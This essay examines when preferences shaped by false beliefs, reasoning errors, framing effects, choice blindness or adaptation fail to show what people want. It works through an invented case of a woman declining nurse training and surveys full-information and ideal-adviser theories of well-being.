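# Preferences formed under ignorance, bias or constraint as guides to what people want

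## What it means for a preference to mislead

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. It may show in a choice, an answer to a question, or only an attitude the person never acts on. Anyone trying to give people what they want has to start from their preferences, and governments do this on a large scale. In cost-benefit analysis, a common method for comparing public projects, economists measure how much good a result does people by what they would pay for it. But people form preferences without all the facts, through faulty reasoning, or after resigning themselves to the few options they have. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, point out that false beliefs can lead people to prefer what is worse for them even when they are thinking only of themselves.

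The philosopher Bernard Williams gave an often-used example in *Internal and external reasons*. A man wants a gin and tonic and has a bottle that he thinks contains gin, but it contains petrol. The example raises the question of what he wants.

In Williams's example, a man who wants gin mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin, so he also wants to drink what is in the bottle. Williams thinks that neither want gives him a reason to mix the petrol with tonic. The man wants the bottle's contents only because of a false belief, and although he would still want gin if he knew the truth, petrol doesn't satisfy that want. If he does drink, his wants and beliefs explain his action just as they would if the bottle held gin, and he acts rationally relative to his false belief. So a misled preference needn't be a stupid one, and an onlooker who knows only that he reached for the bottle can't tell that anything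 is wrong.

If a host hands him the bottle he asked for, most people would say the host has not given him what he wants. The rest of the subject is largely about what justifies that judgment.

### Preferences, values and the beliefs between them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to someone and ranks one thing against another. A value is something a person cares about for its own sake, and many preferences can follow from a single value. In the encyclopedia's example, whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture. If you knew only that she picked the wood, you wouldn't know much about what she cares about.

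The philosopher Daniel Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, argues that preferences in economics are "total" rankings, which take into account everything the person thinks relevant. Other philosophers dispute this, but it helps explain why preferences are so prone to error. A total ranking reflects the person's beliefs about the options as well as their values, so a mistake in those beliefs looks like a fact about what the person wants.

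Values can also be broader than single likings. Williams's list of what can move a person to act includes loyalties, patterns of emotional reaction, habits of evaluation and long-running projects, and he stresses that none of these has to be selfish. A project can produce sensible preferences for years and still rest on a mistake. For example, a man might spend a decade restoring a house because he wrongly believes that his grandfather built it, and each tile and timber he chooses might suit the restoration well.

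Philosophers therefore distinguish wanting something as a means from wanting it for its own sake. In *The Problem of Defective Desires* (2005), Chris Heathwood gives the example of wanting to turn on his CD player only because he wants to hear the Pixies. If the player comes on but no music plays, he gets nothing he cared about. His *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2016) describes a woman who wants snow in the mountains only for her skiing trip. If she has to cancel the trip, she is no better off when it snows. The distinction isn't always this clear. A father may want his son to get straight As merely as a means, yet it seems good for the father when he sees them on the report card.

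This distinction matters because most of the uncontroversial errors are in preferences for means. Followers of David Hume hold that a preference is open to rational criticism only if it conflicts with the person's other preferences or is a preference for a means that rests on a false belief. Some add that in the second case the fault lies in the belief and not in the preference. That may be right, but anyone who acts on the preference of the man with the petrol will still poison him.

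In a harder case from Williams's own essay, a person can want an outcome, picture concretely what it would be like, and then stop wanting it. It is unclear whether they corrected a belief about the outcome or came to care about different things. Williams counts this as ordinary deliberation and warns against treating a person's motives as a fixed set. Behaviour doesn't settle what those motives are either. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes being disposed to pursue something, for whatever reason, from being genuinely attracted to it, and an observer sees mostly the pursuit.

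### Ana and the nursing course

An invented case illustrates the simplest kind of error. Ana turns down a place on a nurse training course. Her present job is worth 40 to her, qualifying as a nurse would be worth 100, and trying and failing would be worth 0. These figures cover everything she cares about, including the cost of training and how she feels about taking a gamble. Training is therefore worth 100 times her chance of qualifying.

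| | Chance of qualifying | Worth of training | Worth of present job | Preferred option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What Ana believes | 20% | 20 | 40 | Present job |
| What is true | 70% | 70 | 40 | Training |

Ana reasons correctly from her estimate of 20%. If she knew the true figure, she would prefer the opposite, even though she would still value the outcomes at 40, 100 and 0. By her own valuation, declining leaves her 30 points worse off on average.

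Ana's preference flips at 40%, the chance of success at which training and the job are worth the same. If the true chance were 35%, her estimate would still be badly wrong, but her preference would be right. A preference based on a false belief therefore misleads only if correcting the belief would change the ranking. Even at a 70% chance of success, Ana would fail the training and end up with 0 three times in ten. That would be bad luck, and it would not show that the corrected preference was a mistake.

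The philosopher Richard Jeffrey published a formal version of this structure in 1977. In his model, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the worth of an option is the average worth of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Learning something changes the probabilities but not the worth of each outcome. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in the same year that even addiction, fashion and the effects of advertising could be explained by changes in information, prices and income alone, with preferences staying stable. The encyclopedia questions this, partly because the belief-change models work only under fairly strong constraints, and partly because it would be odd to claim that a child who outgrows a favourite game has merely learned new facts about it. Ana's case was constructed so that only her beliefs change. In real cases it is seldom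 obvious what has changed, and an adviser isn't given a figure like the 70%.

Williams allows that a person can have a reason without knowing it, since they can be ignorant of a fact that would move them if they knew it. He adds that the fact has to bear on the action fairly closely and immediately. Otherwise it is natural to say that the person *would* have a reason if they knew. Ana's chance of passing the course she has just turned down seems to bear closely enough on her choice to give her a reason to train, even though she doesn't know it.

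### Actual, informed and ideal preferences

In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Roberto Fumagalli (2025) sorts the preferences that might guide a helper into three kinds. Actual preferences are the ones people have when they choose, errors included. Informed preferences are the ones they can form from accurate information and careful judgement about their options and circumstances. Ideal preferences are the ones they would have with complete information and unlimited ability to think.

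Ana's actual preference is to keep her job, and her informed preference is to train. Her ideal preference is harder to state, because the 70% chance of passing reflects ignorance. It is the right estimate for someone who knows only her grades and how similar students have done. If there is already a fact about whether Ana would pass, someone with complete information would know it. If she would fail, her ideal preference is to keep her job, which matches her mistaken actual preference and conflicts with her well-informed one. An ideal preference can therefore differ from a well-informed one, and a helper could be right to recommend training even if an all-knowing Ana would refuse it.

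Informed and ideal preferences both have to meet requirements of information and consistency. Consistency usually means transitivity, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. For informed preferences, Fumagalli treats both requirements as matters of degree that can vary with the person and the choice, so a preference can qualify despite some missing facts and some inconsistency. This makes the informed standard usable, but it also means that somebody has to decide how much information is enough. Critics such as the economist Robert Sugden object that even "complete information" can't be defined without first judging what matters.

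### Part of a good life, or a sign of one

One view is that we should satisfy people's preferences because a good life consists in getting what you want. On this view, a preference is satisfied when the thing preferred comes about, even if the person isn't pleased or never hears of it. The other view is that preferences are useful evidence of well-being, because people tend to know what is good for them. Well-being itself may then be something else, such as happiness, or goods like health and friendship.

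Economists have held both views, and Heathwood traces the shift from one to the other. In 1920, A. C. Pigou took welfare to consist of states of mind and used desires to measure them indirectly in money. Later economists dropped the states of mind and treated preference satisfaction as welfare itself. John Harsanyi wrote in 1977 that a person's own wants and preferences are the ultimate criterion of what is good for them.

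Ill-informed wants seem to refute the view that well-being consists in getting what one wants. A thirsty man wants to drink from a river, not knowing that it is polluted, so he drinks and falls ill. Many defenders of the view respond by counting only the wants he would have if he knew the facts. Heathwood thinks they abandon his actual wants too early. Up to a few minutes after he drinks, before he gets sick, the man's life has gone better than it would have if he had stayed thirsty. But his life as a whole goes worse, because the illness frustrates a great many of his other wants. The drink was good in itself but bad on balance, and we can reach that verdict by adding up his actual wants, without asking what he would want if he were better informed.

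That sum must include only things wanted for their own sake. Otherwise, it would count the useless snow as a gain for the skier. But this restriction doesn't exclude every ill-informed want. Heathwood describes someone who longs for a slice of cherry pie, unaware that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. He wants the pie for its own sake, so the want stays in the sum, and the sickness has to outweigh it.

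Ana's preference for her job over training is mostly about means, so satisfying it adds nothing to her well-being by itself. Her well-being depends on how much of what she cares about she ends up having, and her error matters because it leaves her with less. Theorists who count informed wants and those who add up actual ones both judge her life by her own standards.

On the evidential view, an error matters for a different reason, because it makes a preference unreliable evidence of what is good for the person. Gil Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, lists the conditions that Hausman sets for treating a choice as such evidence. The person must have true beliefs about the alternatives, be a competent judge of what is good for them, and be aiming at their own good. A woman who meets all three conditions will not drink something that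 contains arsenic. A woman who does drink it may not know what arsenic is, or may be unable to judge whether death would be bad for her. She may also drink it knowingly, because her death is the only way to convince the authorities that the water supply of millions is poisonous. In each case her choice is poor evidence about her own well-being, but teaching her about arsenic would fix the problem only in the first.

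Ana does not meet the first condition. Once we learn about the 20%, her refusal is no longer much evidence of whether nursing would be good for her. Hausman (2012) concludes in *Why Satisfy Preferences?* that there is little reason to satisfy preferences when they are not good evidence of welfare.

The two views differ most after the preference has been corrected. Suppose Ana now knows her true chance, has spent a month on a ward, has thought it over carefully, and still puts nursing at 100. If informed preferences make up her well-being, she can no longer be wrong about how good nursing would be for her. Hausman and McPherson disagree, because they hold that preferring something never makes it better for the person, whatever conditions the preference meets. On their view, the 100 is still only evidence, which other facts could outweigh. A helper who agrees with them may count a survey of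 how satisfied working nurses are against Ana's own figure. A helper who thinks well-being consists in satisfying informed preferences may use the same survey only to find out what Ana would want.

An advantage of the evidential view is that people can use it without first settling what well-being is. But Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, objects that the view's defenders have yet to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or are the best evidence available. Hausman uses platitudes, such as that illness makes people worse off, to tell when people are judging well. Hersch replies that platitudes equally support using life-satisfaction surveys and life-expectancy figures, so they give no guidance when those measures disagree with what people choose. Fumagalli adds that it is hard to say whether preferences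 track well-being without some theory of what well-being is. These objections have force, but they matter most where the measures conflict. In Ana's case as first described, either view supports telling her the true figure.

An adviser to a real Ana would first have to find out why she refuses, because a wrong estimate and sour grapes (the habit of scorning what one cannot have) call for different help. The adviser would then need a standard for correcting her preference, perhaps what a fully informed Ana would advise, as well as a way to apply it and a check that Ana still wants the result. Finally, the adviser would have to decide whether to act on the corrected preference or leave her refusal alone.

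## Sorting out what is wrong with a preference

Ana turned down the nursing course because she thought she had a 20% chance of qualifying, when her chance was actually 70%. She could have arrived at the wrong estimate in more than one way, and she could also have refused for reasons that had little to do with it.

Perhaps nobody told her how students like her usually do. If so, the fault is a false or missing belief, and we can identify it by whether her preference changes when someone tells her.

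Ana may instead have all the figures but misread them. Suppose that 100 students took the course last year. Forty had weak maths grades. Fifteen students failed, and 12 of them had weak maths. Ana's maths is weak too. She sees that 80% of those who failed had weak maths and concludes that she has an 80% chance of failing. But only 12 of the 40 students with weak maths failed, which is 30%, so her chance of qualifying is 70%. More facts won't correct this reasoning error, because she already has them, but she will change her mind if someone shows her the mistake.

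A third possibility is an elicitation effect, where the answer depends on how the question is asked, even though the options are the same. Ana might say yes if an adviser tells her that 70% of students like her qualify, but no if the adviser tells her that 30% fail.

Finally, Ana's preference may be adaptive, meaning that she formed it because other options were, or seemed, out of reach. If she could never have afforded to train as a nurse, it may have hurt less to decide that nursing was a bad job. The sign of this is that her opinion of nursing rises once a grant lets her afford the course.

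None of these signs is foolproof. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, the economists Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) point out that mentioning an irrelevant fact can change people's choices, because they take it as a hint about what the experimenter wants. A relevant fact can also leave a choice unchanged, because the person had already taken it into account. Ana might take a grant as a sign that somebody thinks people like her can pass. Her change of mind would then be partly an ordinary correction of a belief.

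A choice can also have several faults at once. Suppose Ana believes the 20% figure and also values qualifying at only 50, when she would have valued it at 100 if the course hadn't seemed out of reach for so long. She still values her present job at 40.

| What changes | Chance of qualifying | Worth of qualifying | Worth of training | Preferred option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 50 | 10 | Present job |
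| She learns her true chance | 70% | 50 | 35 | Present job |
| The course comes within reach | 20% | 100 | 20 | Present job |
| Both | 70% | 100 | 70 | Training |

An adviser who told her the true figure and watched her refuse again would probably conclude that the false belief didn't matter. In fact it mattered a good deal, but the other fault was enough to keep the refusal in place. So a preference that survives one correction may still be a misled one. (Whether 100 has a better claim than 50 to be Ana's own view is a separate and harder problem.)

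### Misdescribing the options and choosing badly among them

Economists divide up errors in a related but different way. Bernheim, Charles Sprenger and their co-authors call a choice "improvable" if someone with the chooser's information and aims, but a perfect ability to work out the best option, would choose differently. They avoid the word "mistake" because a shortcut that sometimes gives a slightly worse result may be worth using for the effort it saves.

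In their terms, *characterization failure* is being wrong about what one's options are or what they will lead to. Ana's ignorance and her confusion over the maths grades both count, since both lead her to misjudge her chance of qualifying. *Optimization failure* is failing to pick the best option by one's own standards. For example, someone choosing a pension might understand all thirty funds on offer but compare only the first three.

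The authors also define a *judgment failure*, which is having the wrong objective, but they doubt that anyone could prove one. Suppose a critic claims that people who drink a lot of sugary drinks put too little weight on their health. The critic could show that these people forget about their health when they choose, have false beliefs about the risks, or don't grasp how the risks affect the length and quality of their lives. All of those are characterization failures. If someone knows all the consequences and still thinks the drink is worth it, the critic has no further facts to point to.

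Optimization failure is hard to prove. A researcher can find a characterization failure by asking people what they think their options are and comparing the answers with the truth. In an optimization failure, people describe their options correctly, so the researcher would have to show that the choice doesn't fit what the person wants, and the main evidence of what people want is what they choose. Bernheim and colleagues give the example of a person who dislikes risk but finds it tiring to work out how much. For small sums, this person might pick whichever gamble pays more on average. They would understand the gambles perfectly, so no question about the gambles would reveal that they had settled for an approximation.

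The study got around this by using tasks with a right answer. Its 999 participants, recruited online, each made 20 choices between bags of coloured tickets. Some were ordinary gambles, such as $14 for certain against a 50% chance of $30. In others, every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, but participants had to work out what it was. With the same numbers, the choice is between $14 and half of $30, and anyone who wants more money should take the $15. Roughly two-thirds of the participants also filled in a table before each choice to show what they thought each ticket paid and how likely it was.

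When people filled in the table correctly for a risk-free choice, they picked the larger amount 97% of the time, compared with 65% when they got the table wrong. Misdescribing the options clearly leads to many wrong choices, but about a quarter of the wrong choices came from people whose tables were right. The researchers suspect that these people didn't trust their own arithmetic, since they tended to avoid the option that needed a calculation. They expect the tables to miss even more mistakes in risky choices, where the missed mistakes can't be counted because no answer is objectively right.

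They also tried two methods that might detect what the tables miss. One asks people how confident they are in each choice. The other, pattern matching, looks for the same pattern of choices in a task where it would definitely be an error. The pattern here was caution. Participants took the certain amount in about three-quarters of the simple gambles, although the gamble had the higher average payoff in half of them.

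The two methods led to opposite conclusions. People took the safer option in 78% of the choices where they rated their confidence at 50 or more out of 100, but in only 43% of the rest, which suggests the gamblers are making the errors. In the risk-free tasks, people who hadn't filled in tables beforehand picked the equivalent of the certain amount 64% of the time, when 50% would have been correct. This suggests the cautious people are making the errors.

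Follow-up experiments cast doubt on both. Another 600 people explained why they had been less than fully confident. For half of the risky choices, the reason they rated highest was that the option they had picked might turn out badly, and people can worry about that without thinking they made the wrong choice. As for pattern matching, many participants did not notice that the risk-free tasks carried no risk. Those who misread a task this way chose the "safe" option 71% of the time, compared with 53% for everyone else.

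The economist Ryan Oprea, who has used pattern matching to argue that odd attitudes to risk are mostly errors, disputes a similar criticism of his own experiments. He thinks that people who fail comprehension questions are inattentive and take the same shortcuts everywhere. Bernheim and colleagues reply that, if so, attentive people should be less cautious over real gambles. In their data, attentive people were slightly more cautious. In one experiment they took the certain amount 81% of the time, compared with 75% for the rest. Oprea's data show a slight difference in the opposite direction, so the dispute is unresolved. For now, economists have a decent way to show that people have misunderstood their options, but no reliable way to show that people who understood them chose badly. Statistical models of bias go further only by assuming something about the form the errors take.

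### When the question changes the answer

The best-known elicitation effect comes from a 1981 experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They asked people to imagine that the US was preparing for a disease that would kill 600 people if nothing were done. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. The other group chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths: 400 deaths, or a one-third chance of no deaths and a two-thirds chance of 600.

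*Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) reports that about 70% of the first group chose the certain outcome, but only about 20% of the second group did. The problem is that the preference depended on whether the question mentioned the living or the dead, not that people preferred the certain outcome or the gamble.

The result has been replicated fairly well, though with a smaller effect. When 36 teams repeated the experiment for a 2014 project, they found an effect 53% to 67% as large as the original. In autumn 2020, Gaines tried a version about COVID restrictions on 1,000 Americans and found a gap of only about 5 percentage points, which could easily have been chance. He had reworded the question in a way that accidentally made it easier to see that the two programmes save the same number on average, and this may have reduced the gap more than the pandemic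 did. The pandemic could have reduced it by making people think harder about a disease that was killing people around them, but most of the 11 other 2020 estimates he compared with his own were at least as large as the 2014 one. Within his survey, people who had lost a friend, relative or co-worker to COVID also showed a larger gap, of about 20 points, though there were too few of them to be sure.

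An elicitation effect still seems the best diagnosis, though it is not obvious that this is purely one. The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that the effect comes from loose wording. If people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", they have a different belief about the programme, and the fault lies in that belief. *Exactly*, a 2013 post by Joe and Leif on the blog Data Colada, tested this with more precise wording, and the effect survived. The effect also doesn't look much like a mistake that sharper thinkers avoid. *Working memory capacity and the risky-choice framing effect*, a study of 425 North Americans, found that how much people could hold in mind at once did not predict how strongly the wording of the disease problem affected them, though that is only one measure of mental ability.

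In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, a study using pairs of bets with similar average payoffs. In a typical pair of this kind, one bet gives an 8 in 9 chance of winning $4, and the other gives a 1 in 9 chance of winning $40. Participants chose between the bets in each pair, and separately named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Many people chose the likely win but put a higher price on the long shot. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants did this for every pair in which they had chosen the likely win.

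Such a person can lose money without gaining anything. Suppose she prices the likely win at $3.50 and the long shot at $5, and owns the long shot. She will swap it for the likely win, which she prefers, and sell that for $3.50. If she will then pay $5 for the long shot, she ends up with the bet she started with and $1.50 less. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino in 1973. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to show that the effect would disappear with proper incentives and controls, but it persisted. A common explanation is that people focus on the size of the prize when naming a price and on the chance of winning when choosing. If so, both answers come from things the person cares about, but neither is obviously her real preference.

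### Defending a choice one didn't make

The people in these experiments knew what they had answered. In 2005, Petter Johansson and Lars Hall, cognitive scientists at Lund University, and two colleagues tested what happens when people don't. They showed participants pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) report in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* that participants pointed out the swap only 13% of the time. They usually accepted the swapped photograph and gave reasons for a choice they had never made. The Lund group calls this choice blindness.

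Choosing between attractive faces is not very important, so the group next studied political views. During the 2010 Swedish election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues asked people how they would vote and where they stood on 12 issues that divided the left from the right (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013). For 113 participants, the experimenter secretly stuck a sheet of altered answers over the real ones, changing about seven on average, and then asked them to explain some of the answers. Participants corrected only 22% of the altered answers they were asked to explain, and 92% accepted a total score that put them in the opposite political camp.

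Their voting intentions then moved an average of 16 mm towards that camp on a 100 mm scale, while those of a control group of 47 moved less than 2 mm towards their own score. The researchers conclude that 48% of participants were willing to consider switching sides. That figure is a bit high, since it includes 12% who were undecided both before and after, and 6% who went from undecided to decided. But 10% changed sides completely and another 19% went from supporting a side to being undecided, which is a lot for one conversation.

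Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, measured how long such changes last. They altered two answers for each of 140 participants, who accepted about half of the alterations. When participants rated the same statements again a few minutes later, 73% of the accepted answers had crossed to the other side of the scale, and 41% were still there a week later. Among unaltered answers, 12% had crossed over after a week. The shift was larger in people who had also given reasons for the altered answer. A second experiment with 232 people produced the same findings. According to Strandberg and colleagues, an earlier study of faces by Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, found a change that disappeared within a week.

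Grassi and colleagues doubt that people really fail to notice the swaps. They ran two choice-blindness experiments on a computer, with 64 people in all, and measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. The pupils widened when the computer showed the wrong picture, whether or not the participant mentioned it, and some participants said afterwards that they had noticed and kept quiet. Other experiments also give reason for doubt. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents reported about 10% of swaps at the time and more than half in retrospect. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, the figures were 19% at once and 61% at some point.

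So the 13% figure probably exaggerates how often people miss the trick. But once people know about the trick, they may overstate what they noticed, and their pupils can react to something they aren't aware of. Politeness towards an experimenter also does little to explain why so many of Strandberg's participants gave the altered opinion on a paper form a week later.

### Is there anything underneath?

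Some researchers conclude from this that, on many matters, people have no preference until someone asks, and then they make one up. Hall, in *How To Change the Opinion On Opinion Change?*, asks what opinion polls measure if people will argue against a view moments after stating it. The Choice Blindness Lab's *Publications* page lists a 2011 paper by Nick Chater, Johansson and Hall titled *The non-existence of risk attitude*. If this is true of a given preference, it is no use asking what the person would want without their errors, because there is no answer to recover.

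The disease problem gives the sceptic some support. If 70% of people choose the certain outcome under one wording and 20% under the other, at least half would have answered differently had they seen the other version, but up to half could have answered the same either way. Preference reversals are better evidence for the sceptic, because the same person gives both answers. The best evidence is probably the Swedish work, in which people argued for a policy they had rejected and then kept some of the new opinion. It also suggests that a preference made up on the spot can be quite real a week later.

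Other findings, some from the same experiments, are hard to reconcile with general scepticism. Strandberg and colleagues found that participants restated their unaltered answers to within a couple of millimetres, on average, on a 100 mm scale, even after a week. People were most likely to correct an alteration when their original view was both extreme and confident. About half of the voters whom Hall and colleagues failed to sway said they were ignoring the score because of their ideology or how they had voted before. Strandberg and colleagues also cite a study in which people's party loyalties stayed the same for almost four decades.

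There is similar evidence about risk, the subject of the lab's bluntly titled 2011 paper. An abstract in National Affairs' *Tough Choices* describes research in which people's attitudes to risk predicted outcomes in many areas of life and barely changed after most life events. The caution that Bernheim and colleagues found was just as strong in people who understood the gambles, so confusion doesn't explain it. None of this shows that the stable preferences are good guides. People can remember what they said last week and repeat it, and Ana could hold on to a false belief or sour grapes for years.

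Sceptics also infer too quickly that preferences made up when asked are made up from nothing. Presumably everyone who answered the disease problem wanted fewer deaths. The wording affected how they chose between two programmes that save the same number of people on average, and Lichtenstein and Slovic's bets were also close in average value. People may well work out a ranking only when they need one, using values they already had. When those values make two options almost equally attractive, a small change in how the question is asked can change the choice. The political experiments are harder to explain this way, because most people who care about petrol taxes don't find higher and lower ones almost equally attractive. The sceptics are probably right about the weakly held opinions in those experiments.

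It would help to know in advance which opinions those are. In the 2013 study, people who called themselves politically engaged or certain of their views were no better than others at noticing altered answers. In the 2018 study, people were more likely to notice a change to an answer they were confident in. So an adviser should ask how sure someone is about the particular choice, and ask about it in more than one way.

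Suppose an adviser does this with Ana, and she values qualifying at anywhere from 60 to 110, depending on the question. She may not have an exact value. But with a 70% chance of success, training beats her present job as long as qualifying is worth more than about 57, so training is better on every answer she gives. If her answers ran from 45 to 110, learning her true chance of success wouldn't settle which she prefers, and the adviser shouldn't pick a number for her and call it her preference.

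## Asking what a person would want with full information

An adviser who has found out why Ana turned down the nursing course still has to decide what to use instead of her refusal as a guide to what she wants. The best-known proposal is to ask what Ana would want if she had all the relevant facts and reasoned well about them. Philosophers who define a person's good this way hold a full-information theory. The proposal has changed much since Henry Sidgwick discussed it in 1874, mostly because each version gave the wrong answer in some cases.

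### From foresight to advice

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives the example of someone who wants to take a strong drug without knowing its long-term effects. Sidgwick's proposal deals with this case by defining a man's future good as what he would desire now if he accurately foresaw all the consequences of everything he could do. He would have to foresee them emotionally as well as intellectually, so Ana would have to grasp what a month of night shifts is like, not just know that nurses work nights.

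An accurate forecast can add desires as well as remove them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible. She would lose that desire if she saw what the marriage would be like. Sobel also imagines that he has no desire to taste pineapple but would love it if he did, so an accurate forecast would give him the desire.

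People can also know a fact and act as if they didn't. A smoker may be able to recite the risks of smoking but never think of them when he reaches for a cigarette. In 1979, the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed testing desires by what he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly brings to mind the information relevant to a desire, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. No therapist is needed, and only facts and logic are supposed to change the desire. Brandt called a desire irrational if it would fade under this treatment.

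Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, retells Brandt's example of a Harvard professor considering a job in Los Angeles. To apply the test, the professor is told to ask himself whether he would prefer the new job after cognitive psychotherapy. Suppose (this detail is invented) that he hesitates only because he dreads what his old colleagues will think. He might repeatedly picture how rarely he would see them and how little they would care. If the dread disappeared, under Brandt's test he should disregard it.

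Murphy (1999) notes that Brandt's test includes only established facts, while Sidgwick wanted a perfect forecast. This difference could reverse the advice in Ana's case, because her established 70% chance of success favours training even if a perfect forecast would show that she was going to fail.

Anyone using the test also has to predict how a desire would respond to a treatment that almost nobody undergoes. Brandt tried to keep the test realistic by counting a desire as irrational only to the extent that repeated exposure "would actually diminish it". *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* objects that "actually" doesn't help, since what would happen under an imaginary treatment is still imaginary. The objection seems too harsh, because people make sensible predictions about treatments they haven't had, but it does show that an adviser who uses Brandt's test has to guess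 about psychology as well as look up facts.

In a chapter of *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982), John Harsanyi covered more kinds of error. He contrasted a person's manifest preferences, which show in behaviour, with their true preferences, which they would have with all the relevant factual information, the most careful reasoning possible, and a state of mind suited to rational choice. The second condition covers people who have the facts but misread them, and the third covers people who are too angry or frightened at that moment to use them.

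Harsanyi argued that only this approach can explain how people can want what is bad for them, judged by their own standards. He called the principle of judging people's good by their own standards preference autonomy. On his view, saying that Ana's refusal is bad for her must mean that it conflicts with something she herself wants at a deeper level. He admitted that we often lack reliable information about people's manifest preferences, and have even less about their true ones.

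Harsanyi also thought that some true preferences should be ignored when deciding what is best for society. Sadism, envy, resentment and malice can all persist under full information, since a sadist may fully understand his victim's pain. Harsanyi excluded such preferences because goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another. Excluding them may be the right policy, but it doesn't correct an error, so an adviser who refuses to help a sadist shouldn't claim to be giving him what he really wants.

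All these versions ask what the person would want *for herself* if she were better informed. This goes wrong when being informed changes what she needs. In an essay on the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author give the example of someone who wants to see a film but doesn't know when it is showing. Looking up the session times would be good for her. A fully informed version of her already knows the times and has no desire to look them up. If her good were whatever the informed version wanted for itself, looking up the times would do her no good.

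Information can also change a person's tastes. Shemmer imagines a labourer with little education whose informed self has learned mathematics and come to love proving difficult theorems. The informed self would happily spend the evening on a hard problem, but it doesn't follow that the labourer should.

In 1986, Peter Railton proposed treating the fully informed version of a person as an ideal adviser rather than as someone to imitate. He suggested that a person's good is "what he would want himself to want" if he looked at his actual situation with full and vivid information and no errors of reasoning. The all-knowing filmgoer doesn't need the session times but would want the real filmgoer to look them up. Similarly, the mathematician can see that the labourer would find the problem miserable.

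Railton's own example is Lonnie, a man who feels ill and wants milk when clear liquids would help him. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, explains why Railton thought such facts about a person's good could show up in experience. Lonnie might happen to drink something clear, feel better, and gradually come to want clear liquids whenever he feels that way. Trial and error can bring a person's actual wants closer to the adviser's, even if the person never thinks about advisers.

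### An adviser who has lived every life

No real person could know as much as this approach requires. David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that even an imaginary person might be unable to.

Sobel claims that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. He gives the example of first kisses. To know what each of your possible first kisses would be like, you would have to experience them all, but after one you would no longer be someone who had never kissed anyone. If both claims are right, the ideal adviser can't just live one life after another and compare them.

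The best solution to this problem that Sobel can think of is amnesia. The adviser lives one life, forgets it, lives the next with a fresh mind, and recovers all the memories at the end. Sobel thinks this fails too. An adviser who has also lived a hundred irreverent lives may misjudge a devout one, because suddenly remembering it may be nothing like having lived it. The process might also drive the adviser mad. We could stipulate that the adviser stays sane, but perhaps nobody enough like the actual person to speak for her would stay sane.

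Connie Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, reached a similar conclusion by thinking about character. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review, choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness changes who you are, unlike choosing liquorice ice cream over peach. A normal person has to be a certain kind of person already to appreciate either life fully. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change so completely from one to the other that no stable personality would be left to prefer either.

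Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He adds that her argument doesn't apply to theories that require less, such as knowing everything the person is *capable* of knowing. This reply seems right, and it creates little difficulty for an actual adviser. Ana is comparing nursing with her present job, so she doesn't need to know what it would be like to be an astronaut. She could learn a lot about both options by spending a few weeks on a ward, which wouldn't turn her into someone else.

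Another of Sobel's objections applies even to moderately informed advisers. People's outlooks change over time, so each person has many possible ideal advisers, who may disagree. Ana at 25 and Ana at 60 could both know everything about nursing and weigh what they know differently. Picking one of them seems arbitrary, and it would be optimistic to assume they would all agree.

crazy88 and the co-author reply with a proposal based on Nick Bostrom's parliament idea. We would simulate several versions of the person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, and let them vote and trade. This avoids amnesia, since each version lives only one life. But combining their views isn't straightforward. Suppose three versions of Ana all know that her chance of qualifying is 70%, and all value her present job at 40 and failure at 0. Two of them value qualifying at 60 and the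 third values it at 30. Trying to qualify is then worth 42 to the first two and 21 to the third, so a majority would vote to try, but the average is 35, which favours her present job.

| | Worth of qualifying | Worth of training | Worth of present job | Preferred option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 60 | 42 | 40 | Training |
| Second version | 60 | 42 | 40 | Training |
| Third version | 30 | 21 | 40 | Present job |
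| Average | 50 | 35 | 40 | Present job |

Training wins a vote by two to one, but her present job has the higher average. Trading could change the result again, since the third version cares far more about the outcome and would give up a lot elsewhere to get its way. Averaging also requires 40 to mean the same thing to all three, and it is hard to say what would make that true. Someone could reasonably conclude that when well-informed versions of a person disagree like this, neither option is better for her.

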